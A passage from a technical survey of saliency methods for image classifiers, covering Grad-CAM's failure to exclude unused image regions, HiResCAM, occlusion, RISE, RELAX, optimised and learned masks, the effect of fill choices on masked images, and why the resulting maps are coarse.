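| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

All seven methods put heat on the part of the image that was hidden from the network. Because the measure takes a square root, Grad-CAM's score of 22.7 corresponds to about 5% of the squared heat, so most of the heat was still in the visible part. The scores also varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of 13.4 for Grad-CAM on STACK-MIX. Eigen-CAM scored slightly worse than a uniform map would have. This is less surprising because Eigen-CAM shows activity regardless of class, and the second animal also activates the convolutional layers.

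Enlarging the coarse grid does not explain the heat in the dead zone, because the five rows that the network uses end more than 80 pixels above it, too far for ordinary enlargement to spread their heat there. Better weights do not solve the problem either. Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM, which measure how the output changes, scored only slightly lower than Grad-CAM. A channel that responds to the visible animal should get a large weight, but that weight also applies to its response in the dead zone.

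Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a result about a much simpler network with random weights. It has one convolutional layer with V filters, followed by ReLU, pooling and a linear layer that ignores the lower half of the pooled maps. If V is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value at every position is at least

((V − 20)/√V) × √(h′w′/(16π)) × (τ²/(hw)) × ‖m‖

Here h and w are the height and width of the activation maps before pooling, h′ and w′ are their height and width after pooling, and τ² is the variance of the random weights. The last term, ‖m‖, is the square root of the sum of squared pixel values in the patch under the filter. The bound is above zero for any patch that isn't completely black, and the same formula applies in both the ignored half and the other half.

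The theorem is weaker evidence than the experiment. In a random network, positive and negative weights are equally likely, so the weighted sum at each position averages zero before ReLU. The expected heat is positive only because ReLU sets negative sums to zero. The proof shows that Grad-CAM does not separate used from unused regions before training, but it does not show how a trained network behaves. It also does not cover a standard ResNet at its last convolutional layer, where pooling prevents the linear layer from ignoring particular positions.

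The experiment with the trained network shows that the failure can occur in a classifier with realistic accuracy. It does not show how common the failure is, because ordinary training does not force a large block of weights to stay at zero. In most networks with fully connected layers, the weights for different positions probably differ less sharply than in this network.

### Weighting each position separately

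Draelos and Carin had already proposed a remedy in 2020. Their method, HiResCAM, skips the averaging step and multiplies each activation by its own gradient before adding up the channels:

HiResCAM(x, y) = Σₖ ∂S/∂Aₖ(x, y) × Aₖ(x, y)

In the example with one channel and two positions, this gives 8 at the top and 0 at the bottom, which are the actual contributions to the score. LayerCAM also weights each position separately.

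Draelos and Carin proved that HiResCAM is exact at the last convolutional layer of any network that ends in one fully connected layer. The raw score in such a network is a weighted sum of all the activations plus a bias, and the gradient of the score with respect to each activation is that activation's weight. Adding up the values in the map therefore gives the score minus the bias. If the network also has global average pooling, HiResCAM gives the same map as CAM and Grad-CAM after rescaling.

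To compare the methods on trained networks, the researchers had to use versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without global average pooling. They measured the distance between each map and the locations the network had used, for 20 types of object in everyday photographs. HiResCAM's distance was always 0, but this is not an independent test of the method, because the researchers defined the correct locations by the same calculation. Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 to 3.03 across the object types and networks, which shows that it departs from the exact contributions in networks without an artificial wall.

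People often preferred Grad-CAM's maps to HiResCAM's more exact ones, at least as pictures of an object. Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers both maps side by side for 250 combinations of image and class from the ResNet-34 version. The workers more often judged Grad-CAM's map to be more focused on the object for 18 of the 20 object types, and bigger for 16. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped the labelled objects slightly better, with an average IoU of 31.8% compared with 29.1% for HiResCAM.

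Averaging the gradients can spread heat over more of an object than the network used, which is useful for outlining objects but misleading as an explanation. In two examples from chest scans, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and body wall for lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' experiment, HiResCAM scored 0.0 on both sets of images. The gradients for the bottom nine rows of the grid were zero, so no heat could appear in the dead zone, the bottom 24% of the image, where pixels could not affect the network's output. But the enlarged map was blank over the bottom 61% of the image. Pixels in the 37% just above the dead zone could affect the output through the receptive fields of higher grid positions, yet they could never receive heat.

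Weighting each grid position separately removes heat from positions that later layers do not use, but it does not trace the information at a position back to the pixels it came from. A heat map can therefore highlight the wrong part of the image even if the weights for the grid positions are exact.

HiResCAM's guarantee does not extend to networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG, or to earlier layers of a network. In those cases the gradient measures only the effect of a small change, and multiplying it by the whole activation does not necessarily give that activation's contribution. Draelos and Carin recommend CAM for networks with global average pooling and one linear layer, and HiResCAM for other networks that end in one fully connected layer.

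## How mask-based methods measure importance

Mask-based methods hide parts of the input image, so they don't have to trace values in a late layer back to pixels. They differ from one another mainly in how they choose what to hide and how they turn the resulting outputs into a heat map. They also have to replace the hidden pixels with something, and the replacement itself can change the output.

### Sliding a patch across the image

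Occlusion, one of the earliest mask-based methods, slides a grey square across the image and records the probability of the correct class at each position. Low values in the resulting grid mark the regions the network needed. Zeiler and Fergus introduced the method in the same study in which they observed layers converging during training.

*Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) describes a version of occlusion analysis that produces a full-size heat map. For each patch, the method adds 1 − p′/p to every hidden pixel, where p is the probability for the original image and p′ is the probability with that patch hidden. If hiding a patch lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.2, each pixel under it gains 0.75. Where patches overlap, a pixel's values from each patch are added together. After the last patch, the method divides the map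 by the sum of all its values.

One of Zeiler and Fergus's photographs showed a Pomeranian with a ball. The probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and if the ball was still visible, the network predicted "tennis ball" instead. In another photograph, the most active channel of the last convolutional layer responded to the lettering on a car, but the class probability depended most on the wheel. A region can therefore strongly activate a layer without being the region that most affects the output.

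Hiding a region can also raise the class score. Selvaraju and colleagues gave such regions a different colour in their occlusion maps because they may contain evidence for a competing class. Grad-CAM's ReLU step discards this information. The team tried occluding squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and judged 35 pixels a good compromise between sharpness and smoothness.

Occlusion can miss evidence that appears twice. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, and either one is enough for a high "dog" score. Covering one dog leaves the other visible, so the score barely changes wherever the patch goes, and the map shows neither dog as important.

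### Averaging random masks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hid random combinations of regions instead of one region at a time. RISE takes an image, a class and a number of masks, N, and has four steps:

1. Make a small grid of cells, and set each cell at random to 1 (visible) or 0 (hidden).
2. Enlarge the grid to slightly more than the size of the image, with gradual transitions between cells, and crop it to size at a random offset.
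3. Multiply the image by this mask, which darkens the hidden parts to black, and record the class score as a probability.
4. After N masks, add up the masks, each weighted by its class score, and divide by the number of times a pixel should have been visible.

In symbols, the heat at a pixel is:

RISE(x, y) = (1/(N × E[M])) × Σᵢ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) × Mᵢ(x, y)

Here, I is the image, Mᵢ is the i-th mask, ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and f is the class score. E[M] is the average mask value, which is 0.5 if cells are equally likely to be visible or hidden. Petsiuk and colleagues used grids of 7 by 7 cells and several thousand masks per image.

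The masks use coarse cells because switching pixels on and off independently can change a network's output erratically, much as adversarial changes do. Switching individual pixels also allows so many possible masks that no sample of practical size would represent them. The gradual transitions avoid sharp edges in the masked image.

For each pixel, RISE estimates the average class score over all masks that leave that pixel visible. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that this interpretation is exact if one ignores the enlargement step, which leaves some pixels partly darkened.

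### RISE on an image with four cells

In a simple example, an image has four cells, and the network gives a class score of 0.9 when the bottom right cell is visible and 0.1 otherwise. Each cell is visible in eight of the 16 possible masks.

All eight masks that show the bottom right cell score 0.9, so its average is 0.9. The top left cell is also visible in eight masks. Four of them also show the bottom right cell and score 0.9, while the other four score 0.1, so the top left cell's average is 0.5. The same calculation gives 0.5 for each of the two remaining cells.

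A real image has far too many masks to try them all, so RISE relies on a sample. Suppose the sample contains these four masks:

| Visible cells | Class score |
|---|---|
| Top left, bottom right | 0.9 |
| Top left, top right | 0.1 |
| Bottom right | 0.9 |
| Bottom left | 0.1 |

With four masks and a 50% chance of being visible, each cell should appear twice. RISE adds up the scores of the masks that show a cell and divides by this expected count of 2. The top right cell appears only in the second mask, so its heat is 0.1/2 = 0.05 instead of 0.5. The results for all four cells are:

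| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 masks | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Sample, divided by expected count | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Sample, divided by actual count | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The top right cell scores too low partly because it appears in one mask instead of two, and partly because that mask happens to hide the bottom right cell. Dividing by the number of times each cell actually appears corrects only the first error. Both errors shrink with more masks, but a limited sample still leaves random patches in the map. Petsiuk and colleagues report such noise, especially in images with objects of different sizes.

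An irrelevant region's heat is the average score over all the masks, not zero. In the example, the three cells that have no effect get 0.5. Rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1 moves them to zero here, but it wouldn't if another cell lowered the score, because that cell would have even less heat.

Masking random combinations of cells also helps with duplicate evidence. Suppose the score is 0.9 if either the top left or the bottom right cell is visible and 0.1 if both are hidden. Hiding one cell at a time never changes the score, so occlusion gives every cell zero. RISE gives the two useful cells 0.9 and the other two 0.7, because some masks hide both useful cells.

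LIME, the method Ribeiro and colleagues used in the husky example, also hides random combinations of regions. It then fits a linear model that predicts the class score based on which regions are visible, and uses each region's weight as its heat. In the original four-cell example, an ordinary linear fit to all 16 masks would give the bottom right cell a weight of 0.8 and the others zero. Unlike RISE, LIME separates a region's effect from the average score.

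### Comparing representations instead of class scores

A self-supervised network has no class score to track. Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2021), in *RELAX*, instead measured how much a mask changes the network's representation, the list of numbers it produces for an image. RELAX generates masks in the same way as RISE, but weights each one by the similarity between the representations of the full and the masked image:

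RELAX(x, y) = (1/N) × Σᵢ s(h, hᵢ) × Mᵢ(x, y)

s(h, hᵢ) = (h · hᵢ) / (‖h‖ × ‖hᵢ‖)

Here h is the representation of the full image, and hᵢ is the representation of the image under mask i. Both are lists of numbers. The function s is cosine similarity, which multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products and divides the sum by the length of each list (the square root of the sum of its squares). A pixel gets a high value in the heatmap if the representation stays similar to h whenever that pixel is visible. Unlike RISE, RELAX doesn't divide by the average mask value, but this changes every pixel's value by the same factor.

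Suppose the full image has the representation (4, 3). If a mask changes it to (2, 1.5), the similarity is still 1, because scaling every number equally doesn't affect cosine similarity. If another mask changes it to (0, 5), the similarity falls to 15/25 = 0.6. RELAX therefore doesn't measure changes in the overall strength of a representation. Wickstrøm and colleagues accept this because they expect the proportions between the numbers to carry most of the meaning, and because many self-supervised networks use cosine similarity in training. *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations* (2022), which presents a later method, adds that there is no principled way to choose the settings of some alternatives, even though these settings affect the heat map.

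Wickstrøm and colleagues used 3,000 masks per image. They write that this keeps the error below 0.01 with 99% probability, but their formula gives a margin of about 0.03.

RELAX also produces a second map that shows how much the similarities vary for each pixel. In a photograph with one bird in front and another in the background, the maps for three networks all emphasised the front bird with low uncertainty but differed on the other. The researchers use the second map to remove uncertain parts of the first. But as they define uncertainty, it doesn't reach zero even if every mask produces the same similarity. If every similarity is 0.8 and a pixel is fully visible in half the masks and hidden in the rest, its heat is 0.4 and its uncertainty is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.4)² = 0.08. The values are therefore more useful for comparing pixels than as absolute margins of error.

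The label-free map LaFAM shows where a layer is active, whereas RELAX shows which pixels help preserve the final representation. Neither shows which pixels matter for a particular class. RELAX needs only inputs and outputs, so it also works for image representations that don't come from a neural network.

### Searching for the best mask

RISE and RELAX average over many random masks. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) instead describes a method that searches for a single mask to explain the output. The deletion version of this method looks for the smallest region whose removal makes the class score drop sharply, and the preservation version looks for the smallest region that keeps the score high on its own.

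The deletion and preservation regions can differ because deletion identifies what the network can't do without, while preservation identifies what is sufficient. In the four-cell example, where either of two cells is enough, deletion has to hide both, but preservation can keep just one.

If a mask value of 1 keeps a pixel and 0 removes it, the deletion version minimises:

λ × Σ(1 − m(x, y)) + f(m ⊗ I)

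The first term measures how much of the image the mask m removes, and λ sets the weight of this term relative to lowering the class score f, which is a probability here. The symbol ⊗ means applying the mask, usually by blurring the removed pixels. The search starts from a circle in the centre of the image and uses gradients to adjust the mask over 300 steps. The method therefore needs the network's gradients, whereas occlusion, RISE and RELAX need only its inputs and outputs.

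An unconstrained search for a mask tends to exploit quirks of the network. One mask drew swirls along the rim of a cup, and another added sharp marks to the sky instead of removing a pole. Both lowered the score without identifying the evidence for the class. Fong and Vedaldi reduced the problem by searching for a low-resolution mask, penalising large differences between neighbouring mask values, and shifting the image slightly during the search.

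Anyone can check the resulting masks by editing the image. For a photograph of a truck, the search selected the upper half, and hiding a box-shaped patch there considerably lowered the predicted probability of "truck". Another method had highlighted the back bumper, but hiding a patch there raised the probability from 0.717 to 0.850.

Fong and Vedaldi's formula has a weakness, which Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, set out to remove. It adds up a class score, an area and a penalty for irregular shapes, which have no common unit. Changing the weights changes the mask, and there is no clear way to decide which mask is right. The 2019 version fixes the area in advance and searches only for the best mask of that size:

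mₐ = the smooth mask m that maximises f(m ⊗ I), subject to Σ m(x, y) = a × Z

Here Z is the number of pixels and a is the share of the image to keep, such as 0.1. The class score f is the raw score this time. The method repeats the search for several areas and selects the smallest one that reaches a chosen score f₀:

a* = the smallest a for which f(mₐ ⊗ I) ≥ f₀

Fong and colleagues call the mask for a* an extremal perturbation. In their main experiments, they set f₀ to the score of the unaltered image and tried keeping 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the image.

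To enforce the chosen area, the method sorts the mask's values and compares them with a target list of zeros followed by ones, in which the share of ones equals the area. For a four-cell image with an area of 50%, the target list is (0, 0, 1, 1). A mask with the sorted values (0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 1) differs from it by 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The penalty is the sum of the squares of these differences, 0.06. A large weight on this penalty pushes the mask towards the chosen area and towards values of 0 or 1. A separate smoothing step prevents abrupt changes around fully visible pixels while keeping those pixels fully visible.

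Keeping only the best 15% or so of a porcupine photograph gave a higher score than the full image. Hiding roughly the best 20% lowered the score about as much as blurring the whole image. This suggests that most of the evidence for "porcupine" was in a small area, and that the rest of the photograph slightly lowered the score.

An extremal perturbation is the smallest region the search found that reaches the chosen score, and another region might work just as well. Fong and colleagues conclude that no smaller mask can reach that score. This is true by definition for a perfect search over all mask sizes, but their search adjusts the mask in small steps and tries only six sizes. It considers only smooth masks, so an irregular one might do better. The researchers also applied the method to the channels of inner layers.

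### Training a network to predict masks

Searching for a mask or testing thousands of random ones is slow if there are many images to explain. Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Classify*, instead trained a second network, the Explainer, that takes an image and produces one mask per class in a single forward pass. The classifier's weights stay fixed.

During training, the researchers merge the masks for all the classes labelled in an image into one. They run the classifier on the part this mask keeps and separately on the part it removes. The Explainer learns to reduce the sum of four terms:

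- The classification term is low when the classifier assigns the correct labels to the visible part.
- The entropy term is low when the removed part gives the classifier no reason to prefer any class.
- The area term favours small masks but allows a range of sizes for each labelled object.
- The smoothness term penalises differences between neighbouring pixels.

The first two terms combine the aims of preservation and deletion. Training requires image labels but no outlines of objects. Stalder and colleagues tested the method with VGG-16 and ResNet-50 classifiers on two datasets of photographs, many of which contain several objects.

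A trained Explainer is faster than occlusion, but its masks may not show what the classifier used. Occlusion measures how the classifier's output changes when part of a particular image is hidden, whereas the Explainer predicts which parts matter from what it learned on other images. If it has learned what dogs look like, it can outline a dog even when the classifier relied on the grass. Training on correct labels instead of the classifier's predictions increases this risk. Stalder and colleagues chose correct labels partly to get useful masks for objects the classifier misses, and they assume the classifier makes few mistakes on its training images. A user can check a predicted mask by running the classifier once more, on the masked image.

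### The effect of the fill

All these methods must replace the hidden pixels with something, called a fill, because a convolutional network can't process an image with a hole in it. Common fills are grey, black and a blurred copy of the original. An image with black squares is unlike the photographs the network trained on, so the class score may change because of the squares rather than the missing information. A fill can also create evidence for a class. Petsiuk and colleagues note that an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background may lead a network to predict "balloon".

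In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured this effect with 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They divided each image into 196 squares and removed more and more of them. For a ResNet-50, they painted the squares black. ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, turns each square into a separate list of numbers, called a token, so they could leave out the tokens for the removed squares. The remaining tokens kept their information about position.

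As the researchers blacked out more squares, the ResNet increasingly predicted a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Its predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant squares were blacked out first. With a quarter of the image black, its new predictions were mostly unrelated in meaning to the original ones. The transformer kept its original prediction for much longer, and when its prediction did change, the new class was usually related to the original.

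The comparison changes both the network and the way of removing squares. To separate the two, Jain and colleagues also painted squares black for the transformer. The transformer was still much less affected than the ResNet-50, but more affected than when they left out tokens, so both the network's design and the removal method matter. Other convolutional networks, including VGG-16 and InceptionV3, had the same problem as the ResNet-50.

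Using the dataset's average colour or random colours instead of black had much the same effect. Very large squares caused less distortion than small ones, so the results are hard to apply directly to RISE, which hides half of the image on average, but in large cells with soft edges. Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that the masks in RELAX also shift the distribution of pixel values, but report that this didn't affect their heat maps.

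The fill can change the explanation as well as the prediction. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the ResNet with eight different fill colours and compared the regions it ranked highest. Rankings made with different colours agreed little more than random rankings did. Since the image and the network stayed the same, most of the ranking must have come from the fill or from LIME's random sampling.

They then removed the top-ranked regions and counted how often the prediction changed. For the ResNet, LIME's ranking did no better than a random one, and neither did a ranking from a different network or an optimised mask based on Fong and Vedaldi's method. For the transformer, removing regions in the order of its own LIME ranking changed the prediction fastest.

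These results show that black-filled explanations and black-filled tests are both unreliable for an ordinary ResNet-50 when a large part of the image is missing. They don't prove that the ResNet's heat maps were worthless, because the test's black fill could have changed the predictions whichever regions were covered first, hiding a real difference in quality. The optimised masks also used a black fill, while Fong and Vedaldi normally used blur because constant colours create more artefacts.

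### Replacing pixels more realistically

Blurring a region produces fewer sharp edges than painting it black. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, blurring reduced the distortion for ResNets but did not remove it. Blurring also leaves enough information that the researchers could still roughly identify the class of completely blurred photographs. A small drop in the score may therefore mean only that the network could still use the blurred region.

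Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, found a similar conflict across a wider range of fills, including noise, single colours and shuffled pixels. A good fill should remove information while keeping the image close to those the network normally handles. They measured the removal of information by how far the raw class scores fell, and closeness to normal images by how far the network's internal activations moved from those for ordinary images. None of the existing fills did well on both measures. With most fills, the network confidently predicted a class even when the fill covered the entire image.

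Picard and colleagues' alternative fill is an image optimised to bring all activations in the network's second-to-last layer close to zero. The final layer's output then depends almost entirely on its constant terms, so the fill should favour no class beyond the effect of those terms. This fill offered a better compromise than the others, but it is specific to one network. They developed it for tests that judge heat maps by removing pixels, and these tests have the same fill problem as the heat maps.

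Inpainting uses a second model to replace a region with plausible content, such as grass where a dog was standing. The result can look natural, but what appears there depends on the second model. Inpainting can also leave clues about the missing object or add new ones. Picard and colleagues found that it didn't resolve the conflict either.

One way to check for this is to repeat the analysis with a different inpainting model. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) reports such a check for models that describe photographs. The researchers removed one object at a time and measured how much the description changed. They repeated the experiment with an older inpainting model that works on a different principle and sometimes leaves visible flaws. The main results held, including the finding that the models depended more than people did on an object's size and central position.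 This makes it less likely that one inpainting model caused the results, although both could have distorted them in the same way.

A more thorough approach averages the output over many plausible replacements. Luisa Zintgraf and colleagues did this, but their method took an average of 70 minutes to explain one prediction of a VGG-16, according to Abhishek and Kamath's *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (2022).

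### Adapting the network to masked images

Another remedy is to train the network on masked images. Jain and colleagues retrained the ResNet-50 with half of the squares in each image painted black. The retrained network kept its predictions much longer as they removed squares, and its LIME ranking now did better than a random one. But a heat map for the retrained network doesn't necessarily explain the original, because the two may rely on different evidence. Retraining is therefore most useful for people who plan to deploy the retrained network.

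The transformer behaved almost the same with and without such retraining, as long as the researchers left out tokens instead of blackening squares, so users can explain the original network. This result is strong evidence for leaving out tokens, but convolutional networks have no equivalent operation.

Transformers can still fail when masked regions are filled with black. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) blackened irrelevant parts of a brain scan that a transformer had correctly classified as "tumour". The prediction changed to "healthy", even though the tumour was still visible. Across many scans, random black squares shifted the predictions towards "healthy".

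Their remedy, MCal, leaves the network unchanged and adjusts its raw class scores. If z is the list of raw scores for a masked image, the corrected scores are:

z′ = Wz + b

The method learns the table of weights W and the constants b from pairs of images, each made up of a full image and a masked copy. It adjusts W and b to bring the corrected prediction for the masked copy closer to the network's prediction for the full image. Separate corrections for different amounts of masking worked better than a single correction. On the brain scans, the method improved LIME's rankings, as judged by whether the top-ranked regions alone preserve the original prediction. Sridhar and colleagues report that MCal often matched or outperformed more computationally demanding remedies, such as retraining, across medical images, text and tables.

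MCal needs little compute and works on networks whose weights are private, but its training target is questionable. A random mask sometimes covers the tumour itself, and the correction is still trained to predict "tumour" in that case. The prediction should change when the evidence disappears, so part of what MCal removes may be a legitimate response to missing information.

The researchers' measure of bias can't rule this out. It compares how often the network predicts each class for full and for masked images, and is zero if the frequencies match. A network that ignored the masked images and guessed each class at its usual rate would also score about zero. The improvement in LIME's rankings is better evidence that the correction helps, though those rankings explain the network and its correction together.

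### Using activation maps as masks

Score-CAM uses activation maps as masks. It enlarges each map of a chosen layer to the size of the image and rescales its values to the range 0 to 1. It then multiplies the image by each map, which darkens the areas where the channel is inactive, and runs the network on the result. The channel's weight, which Abhishek and Kamath call the channel-wise increase of confidence, is the increase in the class score compared with a baseline image. Score-CAM then adds up the weighted activation maps and applies ReLU, as Grad-CAM does.

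Satya Muddamsetty and colleagues developed SIDU ("similarity difference and uniqueness"), which also makes masks from activation maps. It applies a threshold to turn the maps into masks of zeros and ones, then compares the full lists of class probabilities instead of the score for a single class. A mask gets a high weight if its probabilities are close to those for the original image and differ from those for the other masks. The heat map is the weighted sum of the masks.

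Score-CAM and SIDU resemble RISE, but they derive their masks from the network's activation maps rather than generating them at random. Their masks therefore tend to follow objects, and the number of masks depends on the number of channels. Unlike RISE, both methods require access to the activation maps. They also have the fill problem, since each masked image is partly dark.

Masks with fixed shapes can also combine regions the network uses with regions it doesn't. If a channel responds to two animals, its mask always shows both. This helps explain why Score-CAM, in the experiment by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, highlighted the animal the network couldn't use. RISE has a way to tell the two apart because its random masks often show one animal without the other.

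## Why the maps and masks are coarse

A heat map for a 224 by 224 pixel image has 50,176 pixels, but most methods compute far fewer separate values and fill in the rest. The detail in an activation-based map depends on the grid of the chosen layer, while the detail in a mask-based map depends on how large a piece of the image the user hides at a time. Smaller pieces take more computing time.

### The grid behind an activation-based map

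The last stage of a ResNet-50 has a 7 by 7 grid, so each cell represents a square 32 pixels wide. The last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 has a 14 by 14 grid with cells 16 pixels wide, or a 7 by 7 grid if the user takes the maps after the final pooling step.

Enlarging a 7 by 7 map adds no information. Each pixel usually gets a weighted average of the nearest cells, so all 50,176 values follow from the original 49. A single high-valued cell becomes a blob that peaks at the cell's centre and falls to zero 32 pixels away in each direction. If an object 20 pixels wide produced the high value, it fills only about a tenth of the 64-pixel square that the blob covers.

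Neighbouring objects can also merge. Two hot spots in the same row look separate only if a cooler cell lies between them, so their centres must be at least 64 pixels apart on a 7 by 7 grid, or 32 pixels on a 14 by 14 grid. Even a finer grid would not link the heat to exact pixels, because each cell's receptive field is much wider than the cell.

### The grid behind a mask-based map

RISE normally uses a 7 by 7 grid too. It shifts the grid randomly for each mask, so the averaged map is smoother than a map of 49 blocks. But each mask still hides or shows areas about 32 pixels wide, so smaller details blur together.

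A 7 by 7 grid allows 2⁴⁹ on-off masks, or about 5.6 × 10¹⁴. Petsiuk and colleagues sampled 4,000 of them for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. The error of an average depends on the sample size and how much the masks' scores vary, not on the number of possible masks, so sampling a tiny share is not a problem in itself.

With 2,048 masks, each cell is visible about 1,024 times, so the standard error of its average score is about 1/32 (1/√1,024) of the scores' standard deviation.

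Suppose the scores have a spread of 0.16, so the error is 0.005. A cell whose average is 0.02 above the background exceeds it by four times the error. Halving the cell's side splits it into four parts, and if each has a quarter of the effect, each is only 0.005 above the background, which is no more than the error. For the parts to stand out as clearly as the original cell did, the error must be a quarter as large, which takes 16 times as many masks, an increase from 2,048 to 32,768.

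This estimate assumes that the spread stays the same. If the class score were the sum of the cells' separate effects, the spread would halve and four times as many masks would be enough. Fewer masks than estimated would also be enough if all the evidence lay in one of the four parts. Many more could be needed if the network recognizes an object only when all of it is visible. An object that covers four cells is fully visible in one of every 16 masks, but after the cells' width and height are halved, it covers 16 cells and is fully visible in one of every 65,536.

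### How much repeated maps differ

*GeoXplain* (2026) reports that when RISE was applied to weather-forecasting models, the average correlation between maps from independent sets of masks rose from about 0.06 with 32 masks to 0.68 with 1,024. This is almost exactly what sampling theory predicts. If the variance of the noise is inversely proportional to the number of masks, a correlation of 0.06 with 32 masks implies 0.67 with 1,024, and a correlation of 0.95 would take about 9,500 masks. The test covered only nine variants of its cases, so these numbers may not apply to photographs.

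In *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021) ran RISE three times on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using a ResNet-50 and 32,768 masks per run, four times the usual number. The three maps agreed closely enough to meet the researchers' standard for only 389 photographs. That number depends heavily on the standard, a maximum distance between maps that the researchers set at the peak of the distribution of distances. Still, some maps differed visibly even with the extra masks. For one photograph of a goldfish, the maps disagreed when the masks left half the cells visible on average but agreed when they left only a tenth visible.

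A finer grid did not always make the maps less stable. In two examples with several dogs, Brunke and colleagues increased the grid from 3 by 3 to 7 by 7, and the heat separated into spots on individual dogs. The differences between runs grew in one example and shrank in the other.

Sakowicz (2022), in *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, tested four grids on 200 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50 and 4,000 masks. He also replaced the square cells with irregular polygons, called Voronoi cells, drawn from 1,000 random patterns. Half the cells were visible in each mask. The deletion score below is the average class probability as pixels are removed in order of importance, so lower is better. Pointing accuracy is how often the highest-scoring pixel lies inside a box around the object.

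| Grid | Cell width (pixels) | Deletion, square cells | Deletion, Voronoi cells | Pointing, square cells | Pointing, Voronoi cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 56 | 0.1257 | 0.1091 | 71.3% | 75.9% |
| 5 × 5 | 45 | 0.1101 | 0.1009 | 78.9% | 80.7% |
| 7 × 7 | 32 | 0.0985 | 0.0955 | 85.4% | 80.7% |
| 9 × 9 | 25 | 0.0928 | 0.0904 | 85.9% | 83.5% |

The widths for Voronoi cells are only averages. For square cells, most of the gain in pointing came before the grid reached 7 by 7, and the further gain at 9 by 9 was smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Irregular cells helped most when they were large, perhaps because random borders sometimes fit an object better than a square does. Sakowicz also observed that grids finer than 12 by 12 needed more than 10,000 masks to avoid noisy maps.

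Computation time limits how many masks users can apply. *SWAG*, by Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues, reports an average of 17.5 seconds per image for RISE with a ResNet-50, so 16 times as many masks would take almost five minutes. A guaranteed margin of error also requires many masks. The formula that Wickstrøm and colleagues derived for RELAX requires about 26,500 to keep a pixel's error below 0.01 with 99% probability.

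### Which parts of RISE matter

RISE combines several choices, including the shape of the regions, the softness of their edges and the formula that turns scores into a heatmap. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (Pihlgren and Främling, 2024) varied these choices separately, testing more than 300 combinations on 1,000 ImageNet images, one per class, with AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

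The researchers divided each image into either a 7 by 7 grid or about 49 superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. The SLIC algorithm finds superpixels by repeatedly assigning each pixel to the nearest centre in colour and position, then recalculating the centres. They softened the edges of the masks by either enlarging a small grid, as RISE does, or blurring a full-size mask. The two techniques gave nearly the same results on the square grid, but only blurring works with superpixels.

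Soft edges also allow heat to vary within a region, instead of giving every pixel in the region the same heat. Each pixel's heat is an average of the regions' heat, weighted by how strongly each region's mask covers that pixel. For example, a pixel covered equally by regions with heat of 0.8 and 0.2 gets 0.5.

The researchers scored the maps by covering each image in ten steps, once starting with the least important pixels and once with the most important. The score is the average class probability in the first test minus that in the second, so higher is better. The table gives average scores in percentage points for blurred masks and four formulas, those of RISE, LIME, PDA and SHAP. PDA uses the average drop in the class score when a region is hidden. SHAP fits a linear model like LIME's but weights masks by how many regions they hide.

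| Regions | Heat varies by | PDA | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square grid | Region | 14.9 | 15.0 | 14.6 | 15.8 |
| Square grid | Pixel | 16.5 | 16.8 | 16.7 | 17.8 |
| Superpixels | Region | 17.1 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.0 |
| Superpixels | Pixel | 17.6 | 18.2 | 18.3 | 18.8 |

Switching from squares to superpixels added 2.2 to 2.9 points when heat varied by region. Letting heat vary by pixel added about 2 points on the square grid but less than 1 point with superpixels. The formulas differed by about 1 point within each row. Pihlgren and Främling conclude that the formula, the focus of most research, has little effect, and that researchers who compare complete methods may credit the formula for gains that come from the regions.

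But the averages understate how much the formula sometimes matters, because they include tests that hide or show one region at a time, where the formulas necessarily rank the regions identically. With 50 random masks, RISE scored 16.0 and LIME 6.8, probably because LIME had to estimate 49 weights and a constant from 50 results. With 4,000 or 8,000 random masks, the two scored 25.6 and 25.8.

The number of masks affected RISE's score more than any choice in the table. With random masks, RISE scored 16.0 using 50 masks, 22.9 using 400 and 25.6 using the full number. Using 400 masks on a coarse grid therefore gave most of the benefit in less computing time.

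The pixel values come from the same 49 or so region values, so the gain from letting heat vary by pixel doesn't mean that the method found finer evidence. When every pixel in a region has the same heat, the test has to remove them in an arbitrary order. With soft edges, it starts near the centre of a hot region, which is often a better guess. The study did not test whether people find the smoother maps more useful.

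### Pooling gradients within superpixels

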